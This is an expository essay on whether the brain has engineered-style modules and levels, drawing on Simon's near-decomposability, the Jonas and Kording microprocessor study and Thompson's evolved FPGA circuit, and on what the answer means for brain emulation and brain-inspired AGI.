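# Is the brain built like an engineered artifact? What the answer means for copying it and for designing from it

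## What it means to treat the brain as an engineered artifact

Reverse-engineering the brain means learning how it works by opening it, measuring the parts and asking what each part is for, as an engineer would with a rival firm's machine. Neuroscientists do this to understand the brain and its diseases. Some computer scientists also see it as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the range of intellectual work that people do.

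People who try to reverse-engineer the brain expect its structure to roughly resemble that of an engineered device such as a radio. A radio has a tuner, an amplifier and a loudspeaker. Each does one job and connects to the next through a few wires, and a technician can repair the amplifier without knowing any solid-state physics. Critics reply that nobody designed the brain and that evolution does not guarantee such cleanly separated parts, so a method that works on radios may fail on brains or give neat but wrong answers.

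### Artifacts, modules and interfaces

An artifact is a thing people make for a purpose, usually from a plan that assigns each part its job. Its architecture is how it is divided into parts, what each part does, and how the parts connect. A module is a part whose elements interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest of the artifact, so an engineer can study or replace it on its own. A module's interface is the set of connections through which it and other parts affect each other. For example, a loudspeaker's interface is two wires carrying a varying voltage.

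Schierwagen (2012) points out in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* that "module" began as an engineering term, used by designers who divide a product into building blocks with specified interfaces to suit the functions they want from it. Nobody specified interfaces for the brain, so calling part of it a module is a claim about how strongly things interact, and that claim can be false. A system can also be divided either by what it does (seeing, remembering) or by what it consists of (regions, cells). These two divisions match in a radio because its designer made them match, but we need evidence that they match in a brain.

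Reverse engineering means working out how a finished thing functions without its plans, well enough to explain or remake it. The biologist John Maynard Smith told the philosopher William Wimsatt that he did this for much of the Second World War as an aeronautical engineer. He picked up pieces of crashed German aircraft and tried to decide whether a difference in where the Germans had put a component was a real advantage or an accident that did not matter.

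Explaining something and remaking it are different achievements, and one can happen without the other. *Modern Alchemy*, by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, tells the story of porcelain. Europeans bought it from China in quantity from the sixteenth century but could not make it. Entrepreneurs tried using glass, soapstone and animal bones. The alchemist Johann Böttger produced true porcelain in Saxony in 1708, roughly four centuries after the Chinese had invented it, and in 1794 Josiah Spode in Britain made a similar material by adding the ash of cattle bones. Success meant matching the properties of the product, which a potter could do without knowing why the recipe worked.

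### Dennett's proposal and Marr's levels

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994), in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, described reverse engineering as a way to explain an existing artifact by interpreting it through the design considerations that must have shaped it. In his example, Raytheon wants to compete with a General Electric widget, so its engineers buy several, run them, X-ray them and take them apart. They ask about every detail, such as why the wires are so heavy or why there is a double layer of insulation, and they assume that General Electric had a reason for everything it put in. Dennett held that nearly everyone in artificial intelligence, himself included, had long thought this was the right way to study the mind as well. The view remains common, and Guest and colleagues cite about thirty publications as evidence. When the method is applied to organisms, natural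 selection takes the designer's place. *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science* presents Dennett's definition alongside one from Robert Richardson, in which the method infers adaptive function from structure.

Dennett himself saw difficulties in treating the brain as an engineered artifact. Two subsystems that work well alone can interfere with each other when joined. Human designers cannot foresee every such side effect, so they insulate the subsystems and give each a single function. Natural selection works without foresight. It produces many poorly insulated designs, most of which fail. In the few that survive, a side effect sometimes turns out to be useful, and one element ends up with several functions. The question of what that element is for may then have several answers, or an answer that depends on what the rest of the system is doing.

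Dennett concluded that biology needs an extra method, building upward from many small interacting elements as researchers in artificial life do. Guest and colleagues go much further, arguing that reverse engineering cannot make sense of things that nobody engineered. That seems too strong, since physiologists found out what hearts and kidneys do by asking questions much like Raytheon's, and Dennett claims thousands of such successes for biology. A narrower doubt remains about whether the brain can be understood in the same way as the heart.

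The part of the expectation that concerns levels comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. He asked three separate questions about any information-processing system: what it computes, what procedure it uses, and what it is made of. A cash register, for example, computes sums. It may add the digits column by column and carry, or count up one unit at a time, and it may do either with gears or with transistors. Marr's levels correspond to these three questions, which all concern the same object. They differ from the levels of organization in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018), which run from atoms through molecules and cells to organs and beyond, with the things at one level making up the things at the next.

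Marr advised starting with the task and, as Dennett relates it, thought that modelling upward from neurons or synapses was hopeless. His advice is safe only if the system has scale separation, meaning that there is a level of description above which finer physical detail makes no difference to what the system does. Engineers deliberately design for this. A digital chip, for example, treats any voltage above a threshold as a 1, so small differences between transistors don't affect the program. How much of a brain a copy would have to include depends on whether neurons have a similar separation.

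### Simon's watchmakers

The best-known reason to expect separable parts in something nobody designed comes from *The Architecture of Complexity*, by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962). Simon imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of about a thousand parts and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work when the phone rings.

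If the chance of a call is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus finishes a watch about 44 times in a million attempts (0.99 to the power 1,000). Hora needs 111 subassemblies per watch, but he completes nine in ten of those he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long. Calculating the expected work exactly gives a ratio of about 2,000, with some 2.3 million part-additions per watch for Tempus and about 1,200 for Hora. Simon's figure is higher because his shortcut counts only about half the work in each subassembly Hora finishes. The difference doesn't affect his argument, and he warned against taking the number seriously. He argued that complex things arise far faster when stable intermediate forms exist. The complex things that have had time to evolve should therefore mostly be hierarchies, systems made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own.

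Simon argued that such hierarchies tend to be nearly decomposable. By this he meant that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through some total or average of what happens inside them.

His illustration was a building with perfect outer walls, well-insulated rooms and flimsy cubicles, and a version with four rooms is small enough to solve by hand. Rooms A1 and A2 form one pair, B1 and B2 the other. Heat flows at rate 1 per hour within a pair and at rate 0.01 between matching rooms (A1 with B1, A2 with B2). The temperature of A1 then obeys

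dA1/dt = (A2 − A1) + 0.01 (B1 − A1)

and the other three rooms obey equations of the same form. Subtract the equation for A2 from the one for A1, do the same for the B rooms, and write a = A1 − A2 and b = B1 − B2. The result is

da/dt = −2a − 0.01 (a − b)

with its mirror image for b. The sum a + b therefore dies away at rate 2, and the difference a − b at rate 2.02. The gap between the average temperatures of the two pairs, meanwhile, shrinks at rate 0.02, about a hundred times more slowly.

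If A1 starts at 30 degrees and the other rooms at 10, then after three hours A1 and A2 differ by about 0.05 degrees, while the two pairs still differ by 9.4. Someone who had studied pair A without knowing about pair B would have predicted 20 degrees for both of its rooms, which is close to the true figure of 19.7, so the first condition holds. The second holds during the slow drift that follows, when pair B's temperature depends on the average of pair A and no longer on how the heat was divided between A1 and A2. One thermometer per pair is then enough to follow the drift. After about six days the gap between the pairs is down to half a degree.

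If the weak rate is raised from 0.01 to 1, each room exchanges heat equally with two neighbours. Differences between the pairs then die away at rate 2, as fast as some of the differences within them, so there is no longer a period in which one can study a pair alone. There is also no longer a reason to pair A1 with A2 rather than with B1, so changing this one number has removed the system's division into parts.

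Simon knew that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and he thought them common in nature only because of arguments like the watchmakers'. He also made two remarks that bear directly on brains. First, in most of nature, things that interact strongly are close together, so an observer can find a system's parts by looking for clusters, but nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. Second, if important systems exist that are complex without being hierarchic, they may to a considerable extent escape human observation and understanding. The hierarchies that scientists report could therefore partly reflect what scientists are able to notice.

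### Levins's objection

The parable leaves out that the parts of an organism keep evolving after they have joined, whereas Hora's subassemblies stay as he made them. A change in one part can survive because another part makes up for it, and after enough such changes neither works alone. Mitochondria, for example, which supply cells with energy, descend from a free-living bacterium. Most of that bacterium's genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus or been lost, and mitochondria can no longer live on their own.

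In 1970 the ecologist Richard Levins classified systems on this basis, in a passage Wimsatt quotes at length. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of those of the parts, such as a mean or a variance, and interactions among the parts do not matter for the question at hand. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, the arrangement of the parts matters a great deal, but researchers can still specify each part completely by studying it in isolation. In an evolved system, the subsystems have developed together and are "not even obviously separable", and it may be hard to decide which subsystems are relevant.

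In Wimsatt's example, an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor, wired in the right way to a voltage source, form a circuit that oscillates, though none of the components does anything like that alone. The circuit is still a composed system that can be understood through ordinary analysis. Levins sees the difficulty in systems whose parts change how one another respond, because measurements of a part in isolation then don't carry over to the same part within the system.

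Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. Schierwagen concludes that cognitive science must abandon the assumption that reverse engineering can explain and duplicate the mind. Wimsatt draws a milder lesson, that evolved systems may need several complementary decompositions, each dividing the same system into different parts. Levins's wording leaves room for that, since parts that are not obviously separable may still be separable. The heart, for example, evolved together with everything around it, yet surgeons can transplant it. So the origin of a system does not settle whether it has modules. But if the system evolved, we cannot presume that a designer gave it modules, and anyone who relies on them has to show that they exist.

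### Two programmes and three questions

Two programmes for reaching AGI depend in different ways on the brain being built like an engineered artifact. The emulation-first programme would copy a brain, with or without understanding it, in a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at some chosen level of detail (a simulation need only match the behaviour). The design-first programme would find the principles behind intelligence and use them to build a new system. Emulation can work even if the brain's parts are heavily interdependent, as long as the model reproduces those dependencies. But it needs a level below which detail stops mattering, or the model would have to include individual molecules. Design-first work needs functions that can be separated from the rest of the brain and used elsewhere, which is not possible if a function is spread across everything else. The prospects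 of both programmes depend on three questions that can be asked of any system, from a chip to a worm.

The parts are *separable* if someone can study one alone and predict what it does within the system, or replace it and leave the rest working as before. The pairs of rooms meet this condition when the weak rate is 0.01 but not when it is 1.

*Are the levels separable?* They are if a coarser description predicts the system's behaviour without the finer detail. After the first few hours, for example, one thermometer per pair is enough to make that prediction.

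*Can measurement recover both?* A system is identifiable if the available measurements are enough to determine its parts and their parameters. A system can have clean parts and levels and still not be identifiable. Suppose an investigator reaches the four rooms three hours late, with thermometers that read to a tenth of a degree. The rooms in each pair have already reached the same temperature, as far as the thermometers can show, and the readings would be the same whether heat flowed within a pair at rate 1 or at rate 10. The separation of levels lets the investigator ignore the fast rate, but it also prevents them from measuring it.

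In 1984 the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg stated this difficulty as a general law. As Dennett reports it, deducing the behaviour of a machine you have built is much easier than deducing the machinery of a black box from its behaviour. Neuroscientists can open the box, and for some animals they have a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. But they then face degeneracy, which means that differently composed structures can perform the same function. Böttger's porcelain and Spode's worked equally well as tableware, so using them would not have shown that only Spode's contained bone.

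## A microprocessor examined with the methods of neuroscience

Scientists can test a method for finding a system's parts by trying it on a system they already understand. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik took this advice from his old mathematics teacher and imagined his colleagues trying to fix a broken transistor radio.

Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. His radio had about a hundred components, roughly as many as a cell's signalling pathway has molecules. The biologists in his story know only that the box should play music. They buy a large supply of identical working radios and sort the components by shape and colour. Then they remove components one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, to see which damage stops the music. One researcher discovers that a long extendable rod is essential and names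 it the Most Important Component. A rival finds radios that play well without the rod but need a graphite object, which is named the Really Important Component. The dispute ends when somebody finds a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. An engineer would have recognised the rod and the graphite object as aerials for different wavebands, and the switch as the means of selecting between them.

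Lazebnik thought these biologists could replace a component that had visibly burnt out, but could not fix a radio whose components were out of tune, because mistuning doesn't change how a component looks or what it connects to. A repairman could fix it, and Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. A circuit diagram gives a value for every component, and anyone who can read one will recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device. He suspected that a proper description of signalling pathways would show a real similarity to radios. When some colleagues objected that cells are too complex for engineering methods, he answered that an approach that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

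The radio shooting was a thought experiment. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) describes a similar one, in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and establishes that the video card is necessary for video. Eric Jonas, a computer scientist, and Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, carried out a real experiment and posted a first version of their paper in 2016.

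### The chip and what engineers know about it

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied seven kinds of analysis from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the problem they wanted to avoid. Neuroscientists need the right data to test their algorithms, but they need algorithms they trust to tell whether they have the right data.

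A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors. They used the rest of the circuit to infer another 1,018 simpler transistors, which hold wires at a default voltage. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so the wiring was enough to build a simulation that runs the original games. Jonas and Kording could therefore read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, whereas no one can record a brain in comparable detail.

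They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and the reconstruction lacked the hardware for a joystick.

Engineers can describe what the chip does in a few sentences. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into control signals. These signals direct the registers, which each store eight bits, and the arithmetic logic unit, which does sums. The chip stores the result and fetches the next instruction. The arithmetic logic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. An engineer can work at any of these levels without thinking about the ones below.

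So the chip has separable parts and levels, and the only open question is whether measurement can recover them. In their preprint, Jonas and Kording wrote in the caption to a diagram of the chip's modules that we can be sure the modules are meaningful "because the designers told us so". Neuroscientists have no designer to tell them this about the brain. The published version of the paper omits the remark.

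### What the seven methods found

Jonas and Kording first analyzed only the wiring. They used an algorithm to sort the transistors in the region that holds three of the registers into types, based on which other transistors each one connects to, through which terminals, and over what distance. One type stores information in time with the clock, and two others mostly act as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another type controls how the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires.

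All the transistors in the diagram are physically the same kind, so these types are roles in a circuit. Jonas and Kording call the result superficially impressive but nowhere near an understanding of the processor. That may be slightly too harsh, since an engineer would accept inverters and storage elements as real parts, one level above the transistor, and none of the other six methods got as close. But the analysis stopped at that level and covered only a small piece of the chip.

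Next came the lesions. Neuroscientists have long studied what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each into its "on" state, and checked whether the system still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 stopped just one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

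A researcher who knew nothing about the chip could have wrongly reported 186 transistors specialised for particular games. MOS released the 6502 in 1975, before any of the three games existed, and its transistors do much simpler things, such as carrying out part of an addition.

A transistor with a general function could still look specialised for one game. Suppose it belongs to a circuit that matters only when a program subtracts, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts before its first frame. Disabling the transistor would then stop only Donkey Kong. If the experimenters had included a fourth game that also subtracts early, the transistor would not have looked specific to one game. Whether it counts as a Donkey Kong transistor therefore depends as much on the choice of games as on the transistor itself. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may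 also have been misjudged, because a fault that appeared only after the first frame would not have counted.

Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum, on every step. They add that neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to do something that uses only one brain function.

A tuning curve plots how often a neuron fires against some feature of what the animal sees or does. Neuroscientists often infer a neuron's function from the feature it responds to most strongly. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clean peak. The paper shows five of them, and none is directly involved in setting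 a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arises because a game runs different code and displays different colours at different stages, so switching and brightness vary together though neither controls the other.

The fourth analysis looked at 64 transistors at once and counted how many switched on in the same brief interval. Almost every pair was close to uncorrelated, which suggests treating the transistors as independent. But a model that did so went badly wrong in predicting how many would switch on together. Both findings can hold because small correlations add up. For N equally variable units with an average pairwise correlation of r, the variance of their total is

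1 + (N − 1)r

times what it would be if they were independent. With 64 units and an r of only 0.05, the variance is about four times as large. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation in real neurons, and often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact. The transistors interact in very simple ways and produce it anyway.

Many brain recordings, including scans, measure the average activity of a large number of cells. Jonas and Kording imitated these by averaging the switching of transistors around several points on the chip. The traces looked quite like brain signals. Their power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, which many researchers regard as a sign of self-organized criticality, in which a system settles at the boundary between two kinds of behaviour. Each region also had its own rhythms. Jonas and Kording had expected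 much sharper peaks at particular frequencies. They know of no reason to think the processor is near any critical boundary, and they regard the rhythms as by-products of the computation that reveal little about where information flows.

They then used these averaged signals to look for influences between regions, with a method called Granger causality. To find out whether region X affects region Y, a researcher fits two models of Y's activity:

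Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₖY(t−k) + error

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₖY(t−k) + b₁X(t−1) + … + bₖX(t−k) + error

X "Granger-causes" Y if the past of X clearly improves the prediction of Y. The version used on the chip also accounts for the other recorded regions. With k set to 20, the method correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. For Donkey Kong, it also wrongly found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

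The method produced mixed results even with a good deal of help. Jonas and Kording took each recording from a circuit they already knew to be a functional unit, so the division into parts was correct before the analysis started. A neuroscientist who places electrodes in a brain cannot be sure that the brain has been divided correctly.

Jonas and Kording applied the last method, non-negative matrix factorization, to all 3,510 transistors. It takes a large table of activity, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and approximates it as the product of two much smaller tables. One contains a handful of time courses, and the other shows how strongly each transistor follows each one. Jonas and Kording chose six time courses because six gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals that engineers know to be on the chip. Two of the six tracked the two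 phases of the clock, and a third tracked the signal for whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. These signals are real, but the chip uses them whatever program it runs, so finding them reveals nothing about what it is computing. Jonas and Kording also needed the list of known signals to interpret the time courses, and nobody has such a list for the brain.

None of the seven methods revealed the adder or the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions. Some could hardly have done so. A tuning curve, for instance, describes one unit at a time, so it cannot show the boundaries between modules. Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive, and say that graduate students learn most of them as standard tools.

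The measurements were enough to copy the chip, even though they did not explain it. To run the games, the simulation needed only the wiring and the rule that a transistor follows. It did not require anyone to understand larger components such as adders. Jonas and Kording pointed out that neuroscientists had no equivalent of the transistor rule. A connectome leaves out how each neuron and synapse turns its inputs into outputs.

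### How far the chip resembles a brain

The obvious objection to the study is that a brain is not a processor. Jonas and Kording agree and list many of the differences themselves, but they reply that most of them should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has a few thousand elements of one kind, it behaves identically every time, and experimenters can do anything they like to it. If a method fails under those conditions, they see little reason to trust it on a brain. This reply works well against objections about noise, size or missing data, but it does not obviously cover four features of the experiment.

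The chip has very little redundancy, and when part of it is damaged, the computer either runs or crashes. Tyler Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, compares the lesion results with an experiment by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues on larval zebrafish. They recorded from nearly every neuron while the fish swam to hold their place against an apparent current, then destroyed small groups of neurons with a laser. Damage to groups linked with movement had widely varying effects. Some fish swam less vigorously, but after damage to an area that researchers thought important for swimming, fish swam more often.

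Benster suggests that such experiments may therefore teach us more about brains than about computers. That seems right, because a graded change in behaviour carries more information than a crash, and an experimenter cannot tell apart 1,560 transistors if disabling any of them causes the same crash. But as Jonas and Kording note, other regions of a brain can take over from a damaged one, and an experimenter may then wrongly conclude that the damaged region did nothing.

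The chip also runs on a clock, which sets the timing of changes across the whole circuit. Jonas and Kording answer that the brain has prominent oscillations that may also serve as clock signals. This is one of their weaker replies, because no known brain rhythm controls neurons as strictly as a clock controls a chip. Two of the six time courses from the factorization followed the clock, and this shared timing may also help explain why transistors that were nearly uncorrelated in pairs still tended to act together. The clock does not explain the misleading lesions or tuning curves.

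A third difference is that the processor's program is stored elsewhere, on the game cartridge. Studying the 3,510 transistors could not have revealed what distinguishes Donkey Kong from Pitfall. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* (2023) emphasizes this difference, treating the running code as the real cause of the machine's behaviour and the hardware as only its instrument, and uses the comparison to cast doubt on the identity of mind and brain. The comparison does not support that doubt, because the cartridge is also a physical object that an investigator can open and read.

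The point does have some force as a criticism of the experiment, though. It explains why no transistor could be specific to a game, and animals differ from the processor in this respect because they store much of what they learn in the connections between their neurons. Jonas and Kording nearly concede the point when they say that lesions would mean far more if the experimenter also controlled the exact code. But the methods also failed to find the adder and the registers, which are in the hardware.

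Three games are a poor set of behaviours, and Jonas and Kording concede more on this point than on any other. They simulated little more than the start of each game, so many of the chip's functions may never have been used. They reply that laboratory animals also perform a narrow range of tasks, such as reaching for a target, and that even a simple task engages attention and several senses at once. This shows that neuroscientists have the same problem, but it does not solve it. Someone who could write programs that each exercise one of the chip's instructions would surely learn more than Jonas and Kording did, and they say that such programs may be possible in future.

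They also suggest other improvements. An investigator who knew that processors contain adders could look for one. Algorithms could search explicitly for hierarchies or compare several different processors. Benster proposes working upwards from a single transistor. An investigator would vary its voltages and record how it responds, do the same to a few connected transistors to identify logic gates, then move on to circuits such as adders, and use the wiring diagram to combine the results. This would probably work on the chip, but Benster is not sure that it would work on a brain. He thinks biologists understand the single neuron reasonably well, but the next step requires knowing which groups of neurons to treat as units, and nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of that kind.

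### Copying porcelain and copying a computer

Engineers can work out how an unfamiliar chip works by taking it apart, partly because they know what to expect. *Modern Alchemy* examines what else makes reverse engineering work by comparing Europe's search for a way to make porcelain with the copying of a computer.

In 1965 IBM began selling the System/360, a range of computers of different sizes that all ran the same programs. In 1967 the Soviet Union invited several allied countries to help build compatible computers. These became known as the Unified System, and the first appeared in 1971. The builders used industrial espionage, legally obtained licences and their own knowledge of computer engineering, but they did not copy IBM's circuits. One model, the ES-1040, had a combination of speed-improving features that no single IBM model had. The American firm RCA also sold computers that accepted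 most of IBM's instructions but worked quite differently inside.

According to Guest and colleagues, the two projects were searches for different things. Someone copying a substance looks for ingredients and a method that together reproduce its properties, such as whiteness and translucency. The search space is huge, since fifty candidate ingredients allow 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations, even before counting the ways to mix or fire them. (The number printed in the paper is more than 100,000 times larger, which appears to be a mistake.) But every matching property is evidence of success, and a potter can learn from a near miss what to try next.

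Someone copying a computer wants a machine that runs every program for the original and gives the same output for the same input. Similar components are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Guest and colleagues give the example of two identical laptops whose screens are uncorrelated because one is playing a film and the other is displaying a programmer's windows. A cheap single-board computer can play the same film as a laptop with quite different hardware.

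Testing a copied computer is also harder. When a program fails on the copy, the engineer cannot tell from the failure what to change. Guest and colleagues cite Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide in every case whether two computers are equivalent. The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so the comparison could be finished in principle, but there are too many states to do this in practice.

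This is why they hold that inferences from one kind of reverse engineering do not apply to the other. They mainly criticize researchers who describe the mind as a computer and then judge their models by how well the models' internal activity correlates with brain recordings. Correlation is a reasonable test for porcelain, but they argue that it is irrelevant or misleading for a computer. The 6502 results lend this argument some unexpected support. The chip's averaged activity and collective correlations both resembled those of brains, yet nobody would conclude that a games console and a cortex perform similar computations.

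Still, the division is too strict. The Soviet engineers wanted a machine that could run IBM's software, so they had no reason to care how IBM's circuits ran it. A neuroscientist usually wants to know how this particular brain produces its behaviour, not just how something could. The internal workings matter for that purpose, and for anyone attempting an emulation. The chip shows that correlation is weak evidence about those workings, not that people who think of the brain as a computer should ignore internal evidence altogether. Experiments that change one part and observe another can provide better evidence.

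### Whether reverse engineering needs an engineer

Guest and colleagues' argument against reverse engineering the mind starts from the size of the search in two earlier projects, copying IBM's machines and copying Jingdezhen porcelain. They say that both projects needed information about how the originals worked or were made. IBM had published a good deal about its machines, and the Jesuit missionary François Xavier d'Entrecolles described the Jingdezhen potters' methods in letters he sent home in 1712 and 1722. Engineers who examine hardware also have strong grounds for expecting separate modules, because designers use modules to make testing and manufacture easier. Nobody designed the mind, so researchers have no recipe to copy and no designer's intentions to discover.

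The porcelain story does not fully support this. Böttger produced true porcelain in 1708, four years before the first of those letters, so the letters, at least, were not necessary. John Maynard Smith also had no plans of the German aircraft he examined, but he knew aeroplanes thoroughly.

Dennett replaces the designer with natural selection, which directly challenges this argument. Guest and colleagues reply in a footnote that even if evolution has something like intentions, there seems to be no sensible way to discern them. But a biologist can find out what a part does without discerning an intention. In the seventeenth century William Harvey studied the valves in human veins and inferred that they keep blood moving towards the heart. He then pressed on the veins of a bandaged arm and found that he could not push the blood past a valve away from the heart. His evidence was how the blood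 behaved, and it did not depend on what anyone believed about where veins came from.

The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Guest and colleagues adopt a definition that limits reverse engineering to extracting know-how from something made by humans. This excludes organisms from the start, so the claim that nobody has ever literally reverse-engineered one is true but not very informative. It doesn't settle whether the questions Raytheon's engineers would ask can be answered for a brain.

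Dennett's position survives this challenge in a weaker form. A valve in a vein has one main effect, and Harvey could isolate it with a finger. An engineer looking for an adder knows that processors have adders and roughly what one looks like. Neuroscientists have a harder time isolating what a part does, and they know less about which parts to look for. Dennett's own account of selection, in which parts are poorly insulated and serve several functions, gives them no reason to expect parts as tidy as an adder. They would have to work out the brain's divisions from measurements, and the methods tried on the 6502 did badly at that.

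Guest and colleagues quote with approval Schierwagen's statement that the brain is a non-decomposable system. It may be, but failed attempts to find its modules are poor evidence for that, because the methods that Jonas and Kording used on a microprocessor missed modules that were certainly there. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of methods fails to find modules 95 times in 100 when a system has them and 99 times in 100 when it has none. After a failure, someone who began with even odds that the brain has modules should lower the probability only from 50 to 49 per cent. Apparent successes need checking too, since the same methods would have led researchers studying an unfamiliar chip to conclude that 186 of its transistors were devoted to particular video games.

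## Circuits produced by artificial evolution

To improve on a fifty-fifty guess about whether the brain has modules, we need to know what selection tends to build when separate parts aren't explicitly rewarded. Researchers can study this by evolving circuits and examining how the best ones are organized. They use an evolutionary algorithm, a program that scores a population of candidate designs, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations.

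### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit a computer can change by writing to the chip's memory. The chip had a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell took signals from its four neighbours, combined them with a logic function and passed signals on. A string of 1,800 bits set what the hundred cells did and how they connected.

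The circuit's input was a square wave at either 1 or 10 kilohertz. Its output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. Engineers would normally supply a clock or timing component for this, but Thompson supplied neither, although many people told him it could not be done. Each cell responds in under 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

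Thompson began with 50 random strings and tested each one on the real chip, not in a simulation. He played it ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order, while an instrument added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

score = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal. Thompson adjusted them to give a score of zero to any circuit that only passed its input through to its output, because otherwise the population got stuck on such circuits. The score also rises with small improvements. In earlier attempts, which failed, he had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1.

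He copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 strings were offspring of parents chosen by rank. They often combined pieces from two parents and had an average of 2.7 random changes each.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one more or less copied its input. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". But the output was improving, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. He stopped at about generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

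### Cells that mattered without being connected

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held constant as many cells as he could without harming the output. This left 32 cells, not the 37 that popular accounts often give.

Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output, so an investigator with only the wiring diagram would have ignored them. When Thompson fixed the value of one in the top left corner, the circuit's output showed stray pulses or changed slightly late. Fixing another, at the bottom right, ruined the circuit's performance. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later probing suggested that they slightly altered the delays of signals passing through or beside them.

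Thompson also loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit from the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model. It worked throughout the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made some errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

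### What the logic diagram left out

Chips like this one normally have scale separation because designers follow rules that create it. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly, so its output soon settles at one extreme or the other. Designers let feedback act only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock, which gives every gate time to settle. Thompson's circuit had many feedback paths and no clock, so its gates were not guaranteed to settle at either extreme.

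Researchers who analysed the circuit a few years later drew its logic diagram, which explained much of its behaviour. When the input goes high, every feedback loop settles to a fixed value within about 20 nanoseconds. The circuit then stays in that state until the input drops, which takes 50 microseconds for one tone and 500 for the other. Within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output shows which tone it was. The researchers measured power consumption and many internal signals but found no activity during the wait that could have tracked how long the input stayed high.

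They simulated the circuit with a wide range of delays and stray capacitances, but the simulation never distinguished the tones. A copy built from separate chips did not work either. They worked out how the later stages turned a small initial difference into a clean output. Their best guess was that this difference came from charge slowly building up or draining away somewhere in the silicon.

The wiring of the 6502 processor and a rule for how its transistors behave were enough to run Donkey Kong, but the same kind of information was not enough to copy a working circuit of 32 cells. Both were made of ordinary digital components, so scale separation depends on how a system is organised as well as on what it is made of. Most neurons send all-or-nothing spikes, which resemble digital signals, but that alone does not prove that finer details are irrelevant.

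Selection keeps any physical effect that raises a circuit's score, whether or not an engineer's description of the parts includes it. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes cites Thompson's circuit as one reason to expect that parts of the brain work in practically inscrutable ways.

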